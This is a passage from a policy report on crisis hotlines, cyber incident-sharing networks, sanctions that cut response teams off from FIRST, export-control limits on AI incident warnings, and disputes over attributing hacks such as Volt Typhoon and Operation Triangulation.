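The Defense Telephone Link is poorly suited to emergencies because the caller has to give 48 hours' notice. It may still have been useful in late 2020, when American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US election. Ruhl cited reports that General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, used the link to reassure his Chinese counterpart, who had good reason to want the call.

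The link went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. China never formally suspended the link, but Elmgren and Koh argue that it became unusable in 2022 because Beijing cancelled several related military talks in retaliation for the visit. In 2023 the Chinese defence ministry said it had declined a call from the US defence secretary because the American use of force against what Beijing called a civilian airship had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue.

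The ministry's explanation reflects a disagreement about what such lines are for. American officials treat them as a safeguard that matters most when relations are worst. Chinese officials have more often treated military contact as something that follows from decent relations and that the other side can forfeit. On that view, refusing contact is a way to express displeasure, much as the Americans expressed theirs through their choice of channel in October 2016.

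The two militaries' maritime talks have fared better. Under the 1998 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), naval and air officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. The meetings are scheduled, so neither side has to declare an emergency to hold one. In September 2001, the officers met to discuss the Hainan collision, which had happened five months earlier. China cancelled these talks and others after Pelosi's visit, but the officers met again in April 2024 and twice in 2025.

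In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren took the MMCA as a model and argued that the two governments can sustain a dialogue when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The record fits their argument, but the MMCA reviews past encounters, so it can't help an officer who needs to know within the hour why a foreign ship is behaving strangely.

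### The 2015 cyber agreement

The most ambitious Chinese-American arrangement on hacking grew out of a threat of sanctions. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial hacking, and China suspended the two countries' cyber working group in response. By August 2015 Washington was preparing sanctions, and Beijing sent a senior security official to negotiate before Xi Jinping's visit, planned for September.

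On 25 September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking to give its companies an advantage. The deal did not cover ordinary espionage. Each side also promised to answer the other's requests for help with cybercrime in good time. The US Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security would review these requests twice a year with a Chinese official of ministerial rank. A hotline would deal with disputes over particular requests.

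This hotline had a narrower trigger than the others, since officials would use it when a specific request had gone unanswered. The ministers met in December 2015, June 2016 and December 2016. The Trump administration replaced their dialogue with a broader one on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met once, in October 2017, and then lapsed. Neither government has publicly described handling a crisis on the hotline.

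The meetings did produce some exchanges about specific cases. After the first one, Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that an investigation had found the theft of millions of US government personnel records to be a criminal case and not the work of a state. American officials had blamed China for the theft and did not publicly accept the finding. But both sides could keep talking because the joint forum let one answer an accusation with a criminal investigation.

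The agreement's effect on Chinese commercial hacking is a separate question. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that intrusions by the China-based groups it followed had fallen from about 60 a month in early 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. CrowdStrike, a competitor, had reported attempted intrusions at seven American technology and drug companies in the weeks after the agreement.

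By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise. China denied this, as it had always denied supporting such theft. The numbers may have fallen partly because hackers hid their work better, since security companies can only count what they detect. The fall also coincided with the work moving from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were harder to spot. Given the dates, I doubt the agreement was a cause of the fall.

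 At most it reinforced a decline that had other causes.

### Lists of contacts

Other measures cover many states rather than a pair of rivals. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 member states include the United States and Russia, adopted eleven voluntary measures on cyber incidents in 2013 and five more in 2016. Under these measures, states name a contact person, share their views on threats and consult one another when an incident could cause a misunderstanding. The OSCE's staff test the contacts with practice messages.

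Consultation is voluntary, and experience with an older OSCE procedure suggests that it may achieve little in a crisis. In February 2022 Ukraine invoked the Vienna Document, the organisation's rules on military activity, to ask Russia why its troops were massing at the border. The rules allow 48 hours for a reply, but Russia did not explain the build-up or attend the meeting that Ukraine then requested.

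United Nations expert groups had discussed a worldwide contact list since 2013, and the UN opened one on 9 May 2024 with contacts from 92 states (Dominioni, 2026, *Confidence-building measures*). A state can name diplomats, technical staff or both. The UN's disarmament office maintains the list and sends everyone on it two unannounced emails a year to see who replies.

An official from that office reported the results of the December 2024 test at a UN meeting, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). The office wrote to 281 people in 112 states and asked for an answer within 48 hours. Of these people, 179 answered in time, 22 answered late and 67 never replied. The official did not account for the other 13. At least one person answered in 92 states, and nobody did in the other 20. The official apologised for testing so close to Christmas, though a real incident might happen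 at an equally bad time.

A reply to a test message shows only that the contact address works. Before the UN launched its Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory, its disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2023), advised that such lists need regular updating and routine contact with the people on them. In March 2025 the UN ran the directory's first exercise, in which contacts exchanged messages online about an invented incident. Over 120 states had joined by October 2025, leaving out roughly 70 UN members, according to Digital Watch's *Advancing the UN Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory* (2025). The directory was on the agenda again in July 2026, at the first full session of the UN's new permanent forum on cybersecurity (UNIDIR, *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, 2026).

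It is still unclear what should prompt a message. At the February 2025 meeting, Cuba asked for a protocol on what information states should exchange and when, Mauritius wanted a standard form and a clear threshold, and Japan suggested spelling out the real benefits of joining. According to Dominioni, the directory has stayed modest because some states were uneasy about adding real-time information sharing or a way to settle disputes, and some objected to using it for political judgements on other states' conduct. Russia, the European Union and Britain were among those that objected to such judgements. These limits keep rivals in the same directory but leave them to work out what to tell each other.

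### When a treaty requires a warning

Treaties on nuclear accidents and disease make warning a duty rather than a choice. The nuclear treaty was a response to the Soviet Union's failure to warn other countries about Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. A reactor there exploded on 26 April 1986, and Moscow said nothing publicly until 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. By September governments had negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It requires a state to notify others at once, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, if an accident releases radioactive material that could cross a border and matter for another state's safety.

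The state that had the accident is the first to judge whether it must notify others, so it can choose to stay silent. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. No government reported a release. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, and many suspected Mayak, a Russian plant that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Rosatom, the state company that runs Mayak, denied that the plant was the source. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone there, so Russia might not have owed a notification even if Mayak was the source.

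The International Health Regulations set a stricter deadline, requiring a state to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of assessing that an outbreak may be an international emergency. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the state to confirm them. Governments added this power after China was slow to report the SARS epidemic of 2003.

The WHO used that power at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. According to its timeline, its China office found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority on 31 December 2019. The WHO asked China for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January. China's government maintains that it informed the world promptly. According to its June 2020 white paper, it began regularly updating the WHO and other countries on 3 January, and the heads of the Chinese and American disease control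 agencies held a call on 4 January. Critics point out that Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 quickly, on 24 November 2021. Within days Britain, the United States and others had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that it was being punished for being good at detecting variants. A government watching this would have learned that a prompt warning can harm the sender more than a late one.

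At Chernobyl and in Wuhan, the duty or expectation to report mattered less than the ability of others to find out. Fallout from Chernobyl set off alarms in Sweden, and patients in Wuhan turned up in hospitals. A government gains little by hiding an accident that it knows its neighbours will discover. The pressure to disclose would be much weaker if an AI system malfunctioned inside a company's own computers.

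### Which channels carried messages

| Channel | Who staffs it | What triggers it | What happened in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Duty staff, round the clock | Missile launches and other set events; cyber inquiries since 2013 | Russia answered in 2016 with a denial, and gave notice of a launch in 2024 |
| US-Russian security staffs' group | Senior officials | Cybercrime cases | The United States left in March 2022 |
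| Beijing-Washington hotline | Leaders' offices | A leader's decision to call | Calls unanswered in 1999 and 2001 |
| Defense Telephone Link | Defence ministries | A request, 48 hours ahead | Reportedly used in 2020, silent in 2022 and 2023 |
| MMCA | Naval and air officers | The calendar | Cancelled in 2022, resumed in 2024 |
| 2015 cyber dialogue and hotline | Ministers and police | Requests for help with cybercrime | Lapsed after 2017 |
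| UN directory | Diplomats and technical staff | Left to each state | 20 of 112 states silent in a test |

The nuclear centres have the strongest record, and they differ from the Chinese-American lines in two ways that probably matter. Their staff send routine notices, so messages are normal and both sides know the format. A notice is also complete once it arrives, while a call on a leaders' hotline needs an answer, which the other side can refuse to give.

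Regular use of a hotline may result from fear, so it doesn't prove that routine procedures lead governments to use one. Washington and Moscow kept exchanging missile notices because each feared how the other might react to a surprise launch. The Chinese-American lines might have stayed quiet in 1999 and 2023 even with duty officers and standard forms, since Beijing didn't think silence put it in danger. The 2020 call supports this reading because it went through when China was afraid, on the same slow link that failed two years later.

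The subject of the message also mattered. Launch notices, reviews of near-collisions and reassurances all gave the recipient something it could use without admitting fault. The 2016 messages accused the recipient, which had nothing to gain from following up. It did reply with a denial, whereas Washington got no answer from Beijing in 1999.

Rival governments use hotlines partly because they fear surprise, and they can't design that fear into a channel. They can arrange the other conditions in advance: duty staff, fixed forms, and enough routine messages that a new one doesn't seem like a threat. After US officials announced plans in September 2026 for an AI incident line with China, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued for such routine contact in *Before the first AI crisis*, writing that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking".

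## How did sanctions and war remove teams from the network?

Response teams have lost contact because laws made it risky to share information that both sides still wanted to share, whereas Beijing chose not to answer Washington's calls. FIRST is an American non-profit corporation, so it has to obey US law wherever its members are.

Export controls restrict what someone may send abroad or tell a foreigner. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutions and people. Americans need a licence to send anyone on it goods, services or information covered by the export regulations, according to the law firm Gesmer Updegrove (2019). The regulations cover "technology", meaning information needed to develop, make, use or repair a product, and a person can export this information by talking in a meeting. A deliberate breach can bring up to twenty years in prison, and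 the department can also fine an organisation for an accidental breach.

When the US Treasury blocks a company under sanctions, Americans generally may not do any business with it. The ban also covers any firm at least half owned by blocked parties, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explained in a note on Operation Zero, a Russian zero-day broker.

Neither kind of law makes a general exception for people trying to stop an attack. American members are also at risk, so moving the organisation abroad would solve only part of the problem. The OpenFabrics Alliance (2019), another US-based technical body, warned its members that the export rules applied to many of them as well as to the alliance.

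### Huawei

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List, citing an indictment over dealings with Iran. US officials also said Huawei gave the Chinese government secret access to its equipment, which the company has long denied. Neither accusation concerned Huawei's work on security incidents.

Four days later the department issued a temporary licence for four purposes, one of which was telling Huawei about security flaws in its own products. It revised the rules in August, and in September FIRST suspended Huawei on legal advice, according to FierceTelecom's *Cybersecurity global forum FIRST suspends Huawei*. FIRST's lawyers thought some of what its members shared could breach the ban, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Android Authority's *HUAWEI suspended from global cyber-security forum,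 so what does this mean?* (2019). The licence was probably too narrow to reassure them, because a member might also share a malware sample or describe an attack on another company's equipment, and neither is a flaw in a Huawei product.

Huawei lost access to FIRST's discussion groups, where members share details of threats, and to its automated platform for exchanging information on malware. FIRST's executive director, Chris Gibson, told FierceTelecom that everyone should work to "limit the impact of sanctions or export regulations on incident responders", and that companies such as Huawei should be able to take part. FIRST promised to work with Huawei and the Commerce Department on the problem. Udemans, a reporter for the technology site TechNode, named Alibaba as a FIRST member at the time, so the rule removed one listed company but not other Chinese members.

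In August 2020 the Commerce Department replaced the temporary licence with a permanent but narrow permission for security research on Huawei's existing networks and equipment. Android Authority noted that other industry bodies had suspended Huawei and then let it back in. It is unclear whether FIRST has also let it back in.

### Why open standards work continued

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, also has an American legal body and faced the same rule, but it changed nothing. In IETF Administration LLC's *Compliance with Recent U.S. Export Regulations* (2019), board chair Jason Livingood explained that the regulations generally do not apply to published information, or to information submitted to a process meant to end in open publication. The IETF works in public and puts its results online for free, so Livingood expected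 the listing to have "little impact".

The exemption makes sense because withholding a document from Huawei achieves nothing if Huawei can download it. An American law requiring a licence to publish would also raise constitutional free speech problems.

FIRST advertises almost the opposite service, a trusted forum for "confidential interactions" among response teams. A message marked TLP:CLEAR under the Traffic Light Protocol would normally count as published once it is released, but one with any stricter label would not. Responders can't avoid the rule by publishing everything, since a public account of an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

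Organisations that did some of their work in private had more difficulty. The IEEE (2019), an engineers' association that publishes journals, issued a statement on 22 May and barred Huawei employees from reviewing unpublished papers. It lifted the ban after the Commerce Department clarified the rule, and replaced its statement on 2 June. Some institutions went well beyond what the law required. According to UC San Diego, the University of California's moratorium forbids exchanging "any technical information with Huawei", which on its face would include information the export rules don't restrict.

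From 18 June 2020, thirteen months after Huawei was listed, a new rule let American companies release certain technology to Huawei for standards work without a licence, as ANSI described in *Request for Member Input on New Interim Final Rule* (2020). The Commerce Department was responding to requests from industry, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Clarifies Rules for Dealing with Huawei in Standards Setting* (2020), a note by the law firm Wiley. The rule did not cover ordinary exchange between response teams.

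### Russia and Belarus

In 2022 international networks excluded members faster than before, and excluded whole countries. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February. On 28 February TF-CSIRT, the network of European response teams, suspended RU-CERT, a Russian team it had accredited since 2005. The next day CENTR (2022), the association of European domain registries, suspended the Russian registry. On 11 March the London internet exchange LINX, where networks connect to swap traffic, suspended the Russian operators Megafon and Rostelecom. FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members later that month.

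These bodies did not all act for the same reason. *LINX Suspends Two Russian Members due to Sanctions* (Neylon, 2022) reports that the LINX chairman cited legal advice. CENTR's board condemned the invasion and said it had to "safeguard trust" in a community that depends on sharing knowledge, a reason that can justify excluding members even when the law allows contact with them.

FIRST's suspension seems to have gone further than the sanctions lists required. CovertAction Magazine, an American publication hostile to US foreign policy, named eight suspended Russian teams, citing the Russian newspaper RBC. Their legal positions differed. FinCERT was a division of Russia's central bank, which the United States had banned Americans from dealing with on 28 February. Another team was the industrial response team of Kaspersky, the antivirus company, which the United States did not put on the Entity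 List until June 2024. However, the United States had imposed broad export controls on Russia on the day of the invasion and extended them to Belarus in early March. FIRST may have decided that suspending both countries was safer than getting legal advice on each team. CovertAction complained that FIRST spared Russian and Belarusian firms that had opened offices in the West, which fits a decision based on location.

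Kaspersky's team had joined FIRST only in November 2020, after what Kaspersky ICS CERT (2020) called a "rigorous assessment". FIRST's chair at the time, Serge Droz, praised Kaspersky as one of the first organisations to support its code of ethics, according to SecurityBrief Asia. Sixteen months later the team received a letter saying its membership was temporarily suspended. In Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky's statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022), the company argued that the decision hurt the whole industry by calling into question "the fundamental principle of trust", a word CENTR had used to justify exclusion.

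The suspensions appear to have lasted. TF-CSIRT still listed RU-CERT as suspended in August 2026, and FIRST announced no readmission in its news feed between late May and mid-November of that year. But FIRST doesn't seem to have expelled the Russian teams. Ransomware.live's *23 CSIRTs / CERTs in Russian Federation*, updated in July 2026, still cites FIRST as its source for the same eight teams.

### Was exclusion justified?

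The strongest reason for exclusion is that FIRST has Ukrainian members. If a Ukrainian team tells all members about a Russian intrusion, the attackers may learn what the team has noticed. The FSB's national team was not among the eight, but officials may still see what other Russian teams receive, however honest their analysts are. Russian law requires operators of critical infrastructure, including banks, to report incidents to a state system that the FSB runs, and Bank of Russia's *Financial CERT* describes FinCERT as the basis of an exchange that includes law enforcement.

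European governments reasoned about Kaspersky in much the same way. Germany's cybersecurity agency warned in March 2022 that someone could misuse the company against its own customers, or attack it without its knowledge, according to Cybersecurity Help's *German security watchdog advises against using Kaspersky antivirus*. Poland's internal security agency asked for sanctions on Kaspersky on 22 April, and the Polish government granted the request three days later in its *Decyzja* (2022). Kaspersky has always denied working with the Kremlin.

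The case against excluding teams is that attacks spread. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments blame on Russian military intelligence, began in Ukraine, crippled companies around the world and also hit the Russian oil company Rosneft. In a more direct example, attackers used a flaw in Huawei's home routers late in 2017 to build a botnet called Satori. Check Point, an Israeli security company, told Huawei about the flaw privately, and Huawei advised its customers how to protect themselves. If nobody had told Huawei, its customers in many countries would have been the victims. But Check Point went to Huawei directly, which suggests that losing FIRST membership slows warnings more than it stops them.

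There is little evidence that the removals caused harm. CovertAction claimed that Russian businesses had lost timely Western updates on malware, and accused American intelligence of hiding behind FIRST, but it named no attack that succeeded as a result. In 2019, FIRST wrote only about what could go wrong. The best-documented loss is small. In March 2022, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay researchers for reporting flaws, disabled Kaspersky's programme and froze money set aside for flaws already reported, according to Vumetric's *HackerOne kicks Kaspersky’s bug bounty program off its platform* (2022).

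The case for exclusion has the same weakness, since it rests on what a Russian service could do with members' messages, not on a known leak. Harm of either sort would be hard to detect, because nobody records the warnings that teams decide not to send, and an intelligence service that read FIRST's messages would not disclose it. FIRST has grown from 492 teams in 92 countries when it suspended Huawei to more than 820 in over 110, according to SecurityBrief UK. That suggests the suspensions did not deter new members, but it doesn't show what information the remaining members no longer receive.

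Instead of suspending a suspect member, an organisation can send it less information, as Microsoft has done with some Chinese companies in its early-warning programme.

### Which AI details could need a licence?

The same rules would apply to an American company that wanted to warn a Chinese one about a dangerous AI system. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, on the Entity List. If an American laboratory found a serious fault in one of those models, its lawyers would have to decide whether a private letter to Zhipu contained "technology". The answer would depend on the details:

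- Network addresses, account names and times of an attack probably don't count, because they do not help anyone build or repair a product.
- An explanation of why a safeguard failed and how to fix it probably does count, since it is information for developing or repairing software.
- Unpublished model weights and training methods are the clearest case for a listed recipient. In January 2025 the department also put the weights of the most powerful closed models on its general control list, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.
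- A model's answer can be sensitive whoever receives it. If a chatbot gave someone unpublished instructions for making a nerve agent, the response that CISA's checklist asks for could fall under the controls on chemical weapons.
- Attack software written by an AI system could fall under controls on hacking tools. In 2017 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinates export controls, exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from its controls on the underlying technology. Russia belongs to the group and China does not. The US version of this exemption does not lift the separate ban on sending technology to companies on the Entity List.

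The more a warning would help the recipient fix the problem, the more likely it is to need a licence. A laboratory could publish the warning instead, but that would give everyone a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. Chinese law could similarly restrict warnings sent from China. In 2020 Beijing added some AI technologies, including speech recognition and personalised recommendation, to its list of restricted exports.

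Sending the warning through governments avoids much of this. A company that reports to its own government exports nothing, the US government can authorise its own messages, and the Chinese government can then tell a Chinese company whatever it chooses. This route takes longer and works only if both governments want to pass the message on.

Direct warnings between companies would need a written exemption. The EU's sixth package of sanctions on Russia included an exemption for resources strictly necessary for running and securing communications networks. It mattered because RIPE NCC, which hands out internet addresses in Europe and nearby regions, had been required to freeze those of sanctioned parties (*Dutch Authorities Confirm Internet Number Resources Fall Within Sanctions Exemption*). An exemption for AI warnings could be narrower, covering only what a recipient needs to contain an incident.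 It would have to be in place beforehand, because a company with a dangerous fault to report can't wait thirteen months for a rule.

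## How does the question of blame stop incident reports?

An exemption would make a warning lawful, but a sender might still keep quiet for fear of whom the recipient would blame. The victim of an attack and the state where it seems to have started fear different things.

A victim that reports an attack reveals its weakness and often how it detected the intruder. In June 2023 Kaspersky (2023) disclosed that someone had been spying on the iPhones of dozens of its employees, an awkward admission for a security company. It also said it had noticed the attack in its office Wi-Fi traffic, so the attackers learned how they had been detected. The attackers also kept track of the repairs, since Kaspersky (2026) reported that a later version of the attack code checked for the exact test release in which Apple had fixed the flaws.

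The state where an attack seems to have started fears that others will treat its report as a confession. Suppose CNCERT/CC found a machine in China breaking into an American water company. A warning would help the company, but it would also confirm that the attack came from China and show that a Chinese state body knew about it. That knowledge matters because, under the UN norms of 2015, states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for wrongful acts in cyberspace, and a government that stays silent can still say it didn't know.

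Even an ambiguous remark about an incident can be taken as a confession. Chinese and American officials held a closed meeting in Geneva in December 2024 about Volt Typhoon, Microsoft's name for a hacking group that Western agencies accuse of breaking into American infrastructure for Beijing. Beijing publicly says the group is a criminal gang. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the Wall Street Journal's account of the meeting, in which the Chinese side linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. A former US official called the remarks indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission, and the newspaper reported them four months later. Whatever the Chinese side meant, its officials now have a good reason to say less in future meetings.

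### From an indicator to an accusation

An indicator of compromise doesn't name a culprit. Investigators get from one to the other through several claims, each of which needs more evidence than the last:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| This address sent hostile traffic | The target's own logs | A faulty log |
| The address belongs to an American university | A public register of addresses | An outdated entry |
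| Someone at the university carried out the attack | Access to the machine or its records | An intruder had taken over the machine |
| An intelligence agency ordered it | Intercepted messages, a human source, or a long history of similar attacks | Someone copied the agency's tools or methods |

A recipient needs only the first claim to block the address. The other two claims are accusations. The 2015 UN report that contains the norms warned that an attack's origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and said that accusers should substantiate their accusations.

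The accusations that followed the February 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin, China, covered every row of the table. They came from the Harbin police and China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center (CVERC), which is separate from CNCERT/CC. CVERC first reported that 63.24% of the attacks it had traced came from the United States. On 15 April the police offered a reward for three people who they said worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. *3 US agents wanted with reward for involving in cyberattacks* (Yuan, 2025) reports that investigators had also found addresses belonging to the University of California and Virginia Tech, and concluded that both universities took part. As support, the investigators cited the universities' NSA-certified security programmes and NSA funding for Virginia Tech.

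That account doesn't explain how the investigators ruled out an intruder on the universities' computers. Chinese experts also said the NSA buys addresses in various countries and rents servers in Europe and Asia to hide its part in attacks. If so, an American address is weak evidence that an American agency was responsible. The police may have had better evidence, but they did not say how they got the names (Bodeen, 2025, *China says it’s pursuing 3 alleged U.S. operatives for carrying out cyberattacks*). The US embassy did not immediately respond.

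American prosecutors also publish names and wanted posters. The month before, the US Justice Department announced a case against 12 Chinese nationals, two of them police officers. American indictments usually contain much more detail than the Harbin notice did, but defendants who stay in China will probably never stand trial, so no court will test the evidence.

### Indicators as ammunition

The Volt Typhoon case shows how indicators published to help defenders can be used in a dispute over blame. On 24 May 2023, Microsoft and the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, announced that Chinese state hackers were inside American critical infrastructure. They published technical traces of the hacking so that other operators could check their own systems for them.

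CVERC used those traces to argue that China was innocent. According to Global Times' *Volt Typhoon false narrative a collusion among US politicians* (2024), CVERC's analysts collected 29 distinct malware samples from the two publications and found 13 of them on VirusTotal, a Google service for checking suspicious files. They picked out five network addresses connected with these samples that a report by the security company ThreatMon had linked to Dark Power, a ransomware gang. CVERC concluded that Volt Typhoon was closer to a criminal group than to a state one, and that American agencies and companies had blamed China to win budgets and contracts. It also complained that the Five Eyes had given no details of how they reached their attribution. This complaint is partly fair, since outsiders had to take the most important step on trust.

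But a shared address doesn't show that two groups are the same, because hackers of all kinds rent or hijack the same servers, sometimes at the same time. ThreatMon had removed the addresses from its report, and in July 2024 CVERC published a second report saying that US intelligence had made it do so. ThreatMon's technology chief, Gökhan Yüceler, denied this in The Record's *Chinese cyber agency accused of 'false and baseless' claims*, saying the company had removed them because further analysis suggested they might be wrong. Trellix, whose research CVERC had also cited, said its blog did not support CVERC's conclusion, according to The Record's *Beijing accused of misusing Western research*.

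ThreatMon corrected a doubtful list, as a careful team should, and the correction became evidence in a dispute between governments. That is discouraging for anyone who publishes indicators.

### Operation Triangulation

Kaspersky's disclosure of an attack on its employees' phones is a good test of whether leaving out attribution keeps a report out of politics. In the campaign, which Kaspersky named Operation Triangulation, attackers used four zero-days to infect phones through an iMessage, without the owner doing anything. Kaspersky described the attack, invited other researchers to help and named no state. It later released a free tool to check phones for infection.

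On 1 June 2023, the day of the disclosure, the FSB announced that it had uncovered an American spying operation on several thousand iPhones in Russia. Some of the phones were registered to foreign embassies, including those of China and NATO countries. The FSB also accused Apple of cooperating with the NSA. According to CyberScoop's *Russian government accuses Apple of colluding with NSA in iPhone spy operation*, Apple replied that it had never worked with any government to put a backdoor in its products, and the NSA declined to comment. *Russia says US hacked thousands of iPhones in spy plot; Apple denies*, a Reuters story in Inquirer, noted that the FSB provided no evidence of Apple's cooperation. Kaspersky said the attacks looked similar to those it had reported, but that it couldn't confirm a link without the FSB's technical details. An official alert from Russia's response team still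 cited Kaspersky's report.

Kaspersky did not name a culprit, but its findings became part of an accusation within a day. Its restraint still helped with the repair. Apple fixed flaws that the Russian company had reported, and the two companies did not have to agree on who was responsible.

Two years later, on 19 October 2025, China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, accused the NSA of hacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said damage there could have disrupted communications, finance and power supply (Fortune, 2025). CNCERT/CC published a technical account the same day. It said the attackers used the same campaign, Triangulation, to spy on more than ten phones and, in September 2022, took a network administrator's login details from one of them. According to the account, they logged in to an office computer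 more than 80 times from April to August 2023, then installed a series of new tools and were still stealing data in mid-2024.

CNCERT/CC gave two main reasons for blaming the NSA. The code of the main data-stealing tool closely resembled DanderSpritz, a known NSA toolkit, and another tool survived restarts by changing the same part of Windows as earlier NSA malware. An NSA official would neither confirm nor deny the allegation. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* noted that no Chinese ally or private company had backed the allegation, whereas more than a dozen countries had joined a US-led accusation against three Chinese companies that August. The Record later corrected the article's first version, which said that China had provided no evidence.

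The evidence is much better than what Harbin published, but hackers leaked DanderSpritz in 2017, so others could have built on it. CVERC's *Volt Typhoon III* (2024) had already described Marble, a leaked American toolkit that disguises code and can insert text in Chinese, Russian or Korean, and argued that technical analysis alone is far from enough to see through such deception. CVERC meant this to discredit the case against China. The American security company SentinelOne replied in *China's Influence Ops* that the report contained no new evidence. But if CVERC's argument is right, it also weakens China's case about the time centre.

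Attack tools also change hands. In March 2026 the security company iVerify and Google described Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. iVerify's co-founder Rocky Cole judged it "very likely developed by or for the U.S. government", though he said he wasn't certain. Kaspersky then concluded that the same author had written the core exploits of Coruna and Triangulation, without naming a state. Together, these findings give some support to Russia's claim about who built Triangulation. But Coruna's later users were apparently Russian spies attacking Ukrainians, followed by criminals stealing cryptocurrency from Chinese speakers, according to Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026). An investigator who found the kit on a Ukrainian phone and blamed its maker would have accused the wrong government of the attack.

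### Does public blame help?

Accusations can also close the channel through which governments might have exchanged reports. The United States and China set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013. On 19 May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army with hacking six American organisations to steal trade secrets. This was the department's first indictment of state-sponsored hackers. It was partly meant to establish a norm against stealing trade secrets to benefit companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Indictment of PLA officers*.

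China responded the same day. In *China Reacts Strongly to US Announcement of Indictment Against Chinese Personnel* (2014), a Foreign Ministry spokesman said the charges rested on "deliberately fabricated facts" and accused the United States of large-scale hacking and wiretapping of its own. That accusation had some force, since the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden had leaked documents describing such work a year earlier. China suspended the working group, saying Washington was not sincere about dialogue. An analyst at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicted at the time that the indictment would do more diplomatic harm than good in the near term, which seems right.

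Defenders of public blame point out that the 2015 agreement came sixteen months after the indictment, and that the fall in Chinese intrusions reported by FireEye began around the time of the indictment, though other causes fit that timing too. Public attribution can also help defenders. Learning that a hostile state, rather than an amateur hacker, has targeted their equipment can persuade an operator's managers to pay for a search. The joint advisory on Volt Typhoon, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre published with its American counterparts, combined the accusation with instructions for finding and removing the intruders.

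The 2015 case is weaker support than it looks. The indictment alone led China to walk out of talks, and Beijing returned only when sanctions were imminent. Washington also got something different from what an incident channel needs. Threats can sometimes make a government stop doing something that others can detect. But an incident channel depends on governments volunteering information that others don't have, and other governments can't punish a failure to report if they don't know about it.

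Routine exchange seems to survive public blame better than official dialogue does. In the week before the Harbin police issued their wanted notice, CNCERT/CC was handling its usual complaints about counterfeit sites with foreign teams and registrars. Six months later the same team published the case against the NSA. Because CNCERT/CC also produces accusations, a foreign team that sends it a phishing report today will probably take that into account when choosing what to include.

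### Can a report leave blame out?

The simplest remedy is to leave the culprit's identity out of the report. Aviation has done this for decades. The international rules on air accident investigation make prevention the sole objective and exclude assigning blame, and countries keep court cases separate. Two governments could similarly agree that an incident notice admits no responsibility and that the recipient won't quote it in public. Kaspersky's experience suggests that such a report can get flaws fixed, but the Geneva leak suggests that the promise of confidentiality would be hard to keep. Leaving out the culprit's identity also can't hide everything, because the recipient would still know that a warning about a machine in Shanghai came from Shanghai.

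A neutral third party could pass on the report instead. For example, after something wiped data from computers at Iran's oil ministry in April 2012, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, asked the security company Kaspersky to look for the cause. Kaspersky found Flame, a large spying program that had infected machines in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. The company announced it on 28 May, the same day that Iran's response team and a Hungarian university laboratory published their own findings. The ITU warned its member states. Kaspersky said Flame looked like a state's work but did not say which state's. Within a week, Microsoft had cancelled the certificates that let Flame pass as genuine Microsoft software, which protected Windows users everywhere.

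The arrangement let Iran get help without asking a rival for it, and let the warning reach every government at once. But the ITU had no laboratory and depended on a Russian company. The anonymity didn't last either. In June the Washington Post reported, citing unnamed Western officials, that the United States and Israel had built Flame. A go-between that exposes a great power's spying tools can't expect that power's support. At the end of that year the United States refused to sign the ITU's revised telecommunications treaty, partly because it did not want the agency involved in internet security. There is no evidence that Flame influenced the decision, but the refusal shows why Washington would be unlikely to accept the ITU as a go-between.

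The most ambitious remedy is an independent body to decide who carried out an attack. In 2017 Microsoft called for one modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same year RAND, an American research institute, proposed a consortium of companies and academics with no government members, in a study commissioned by Microsoft.

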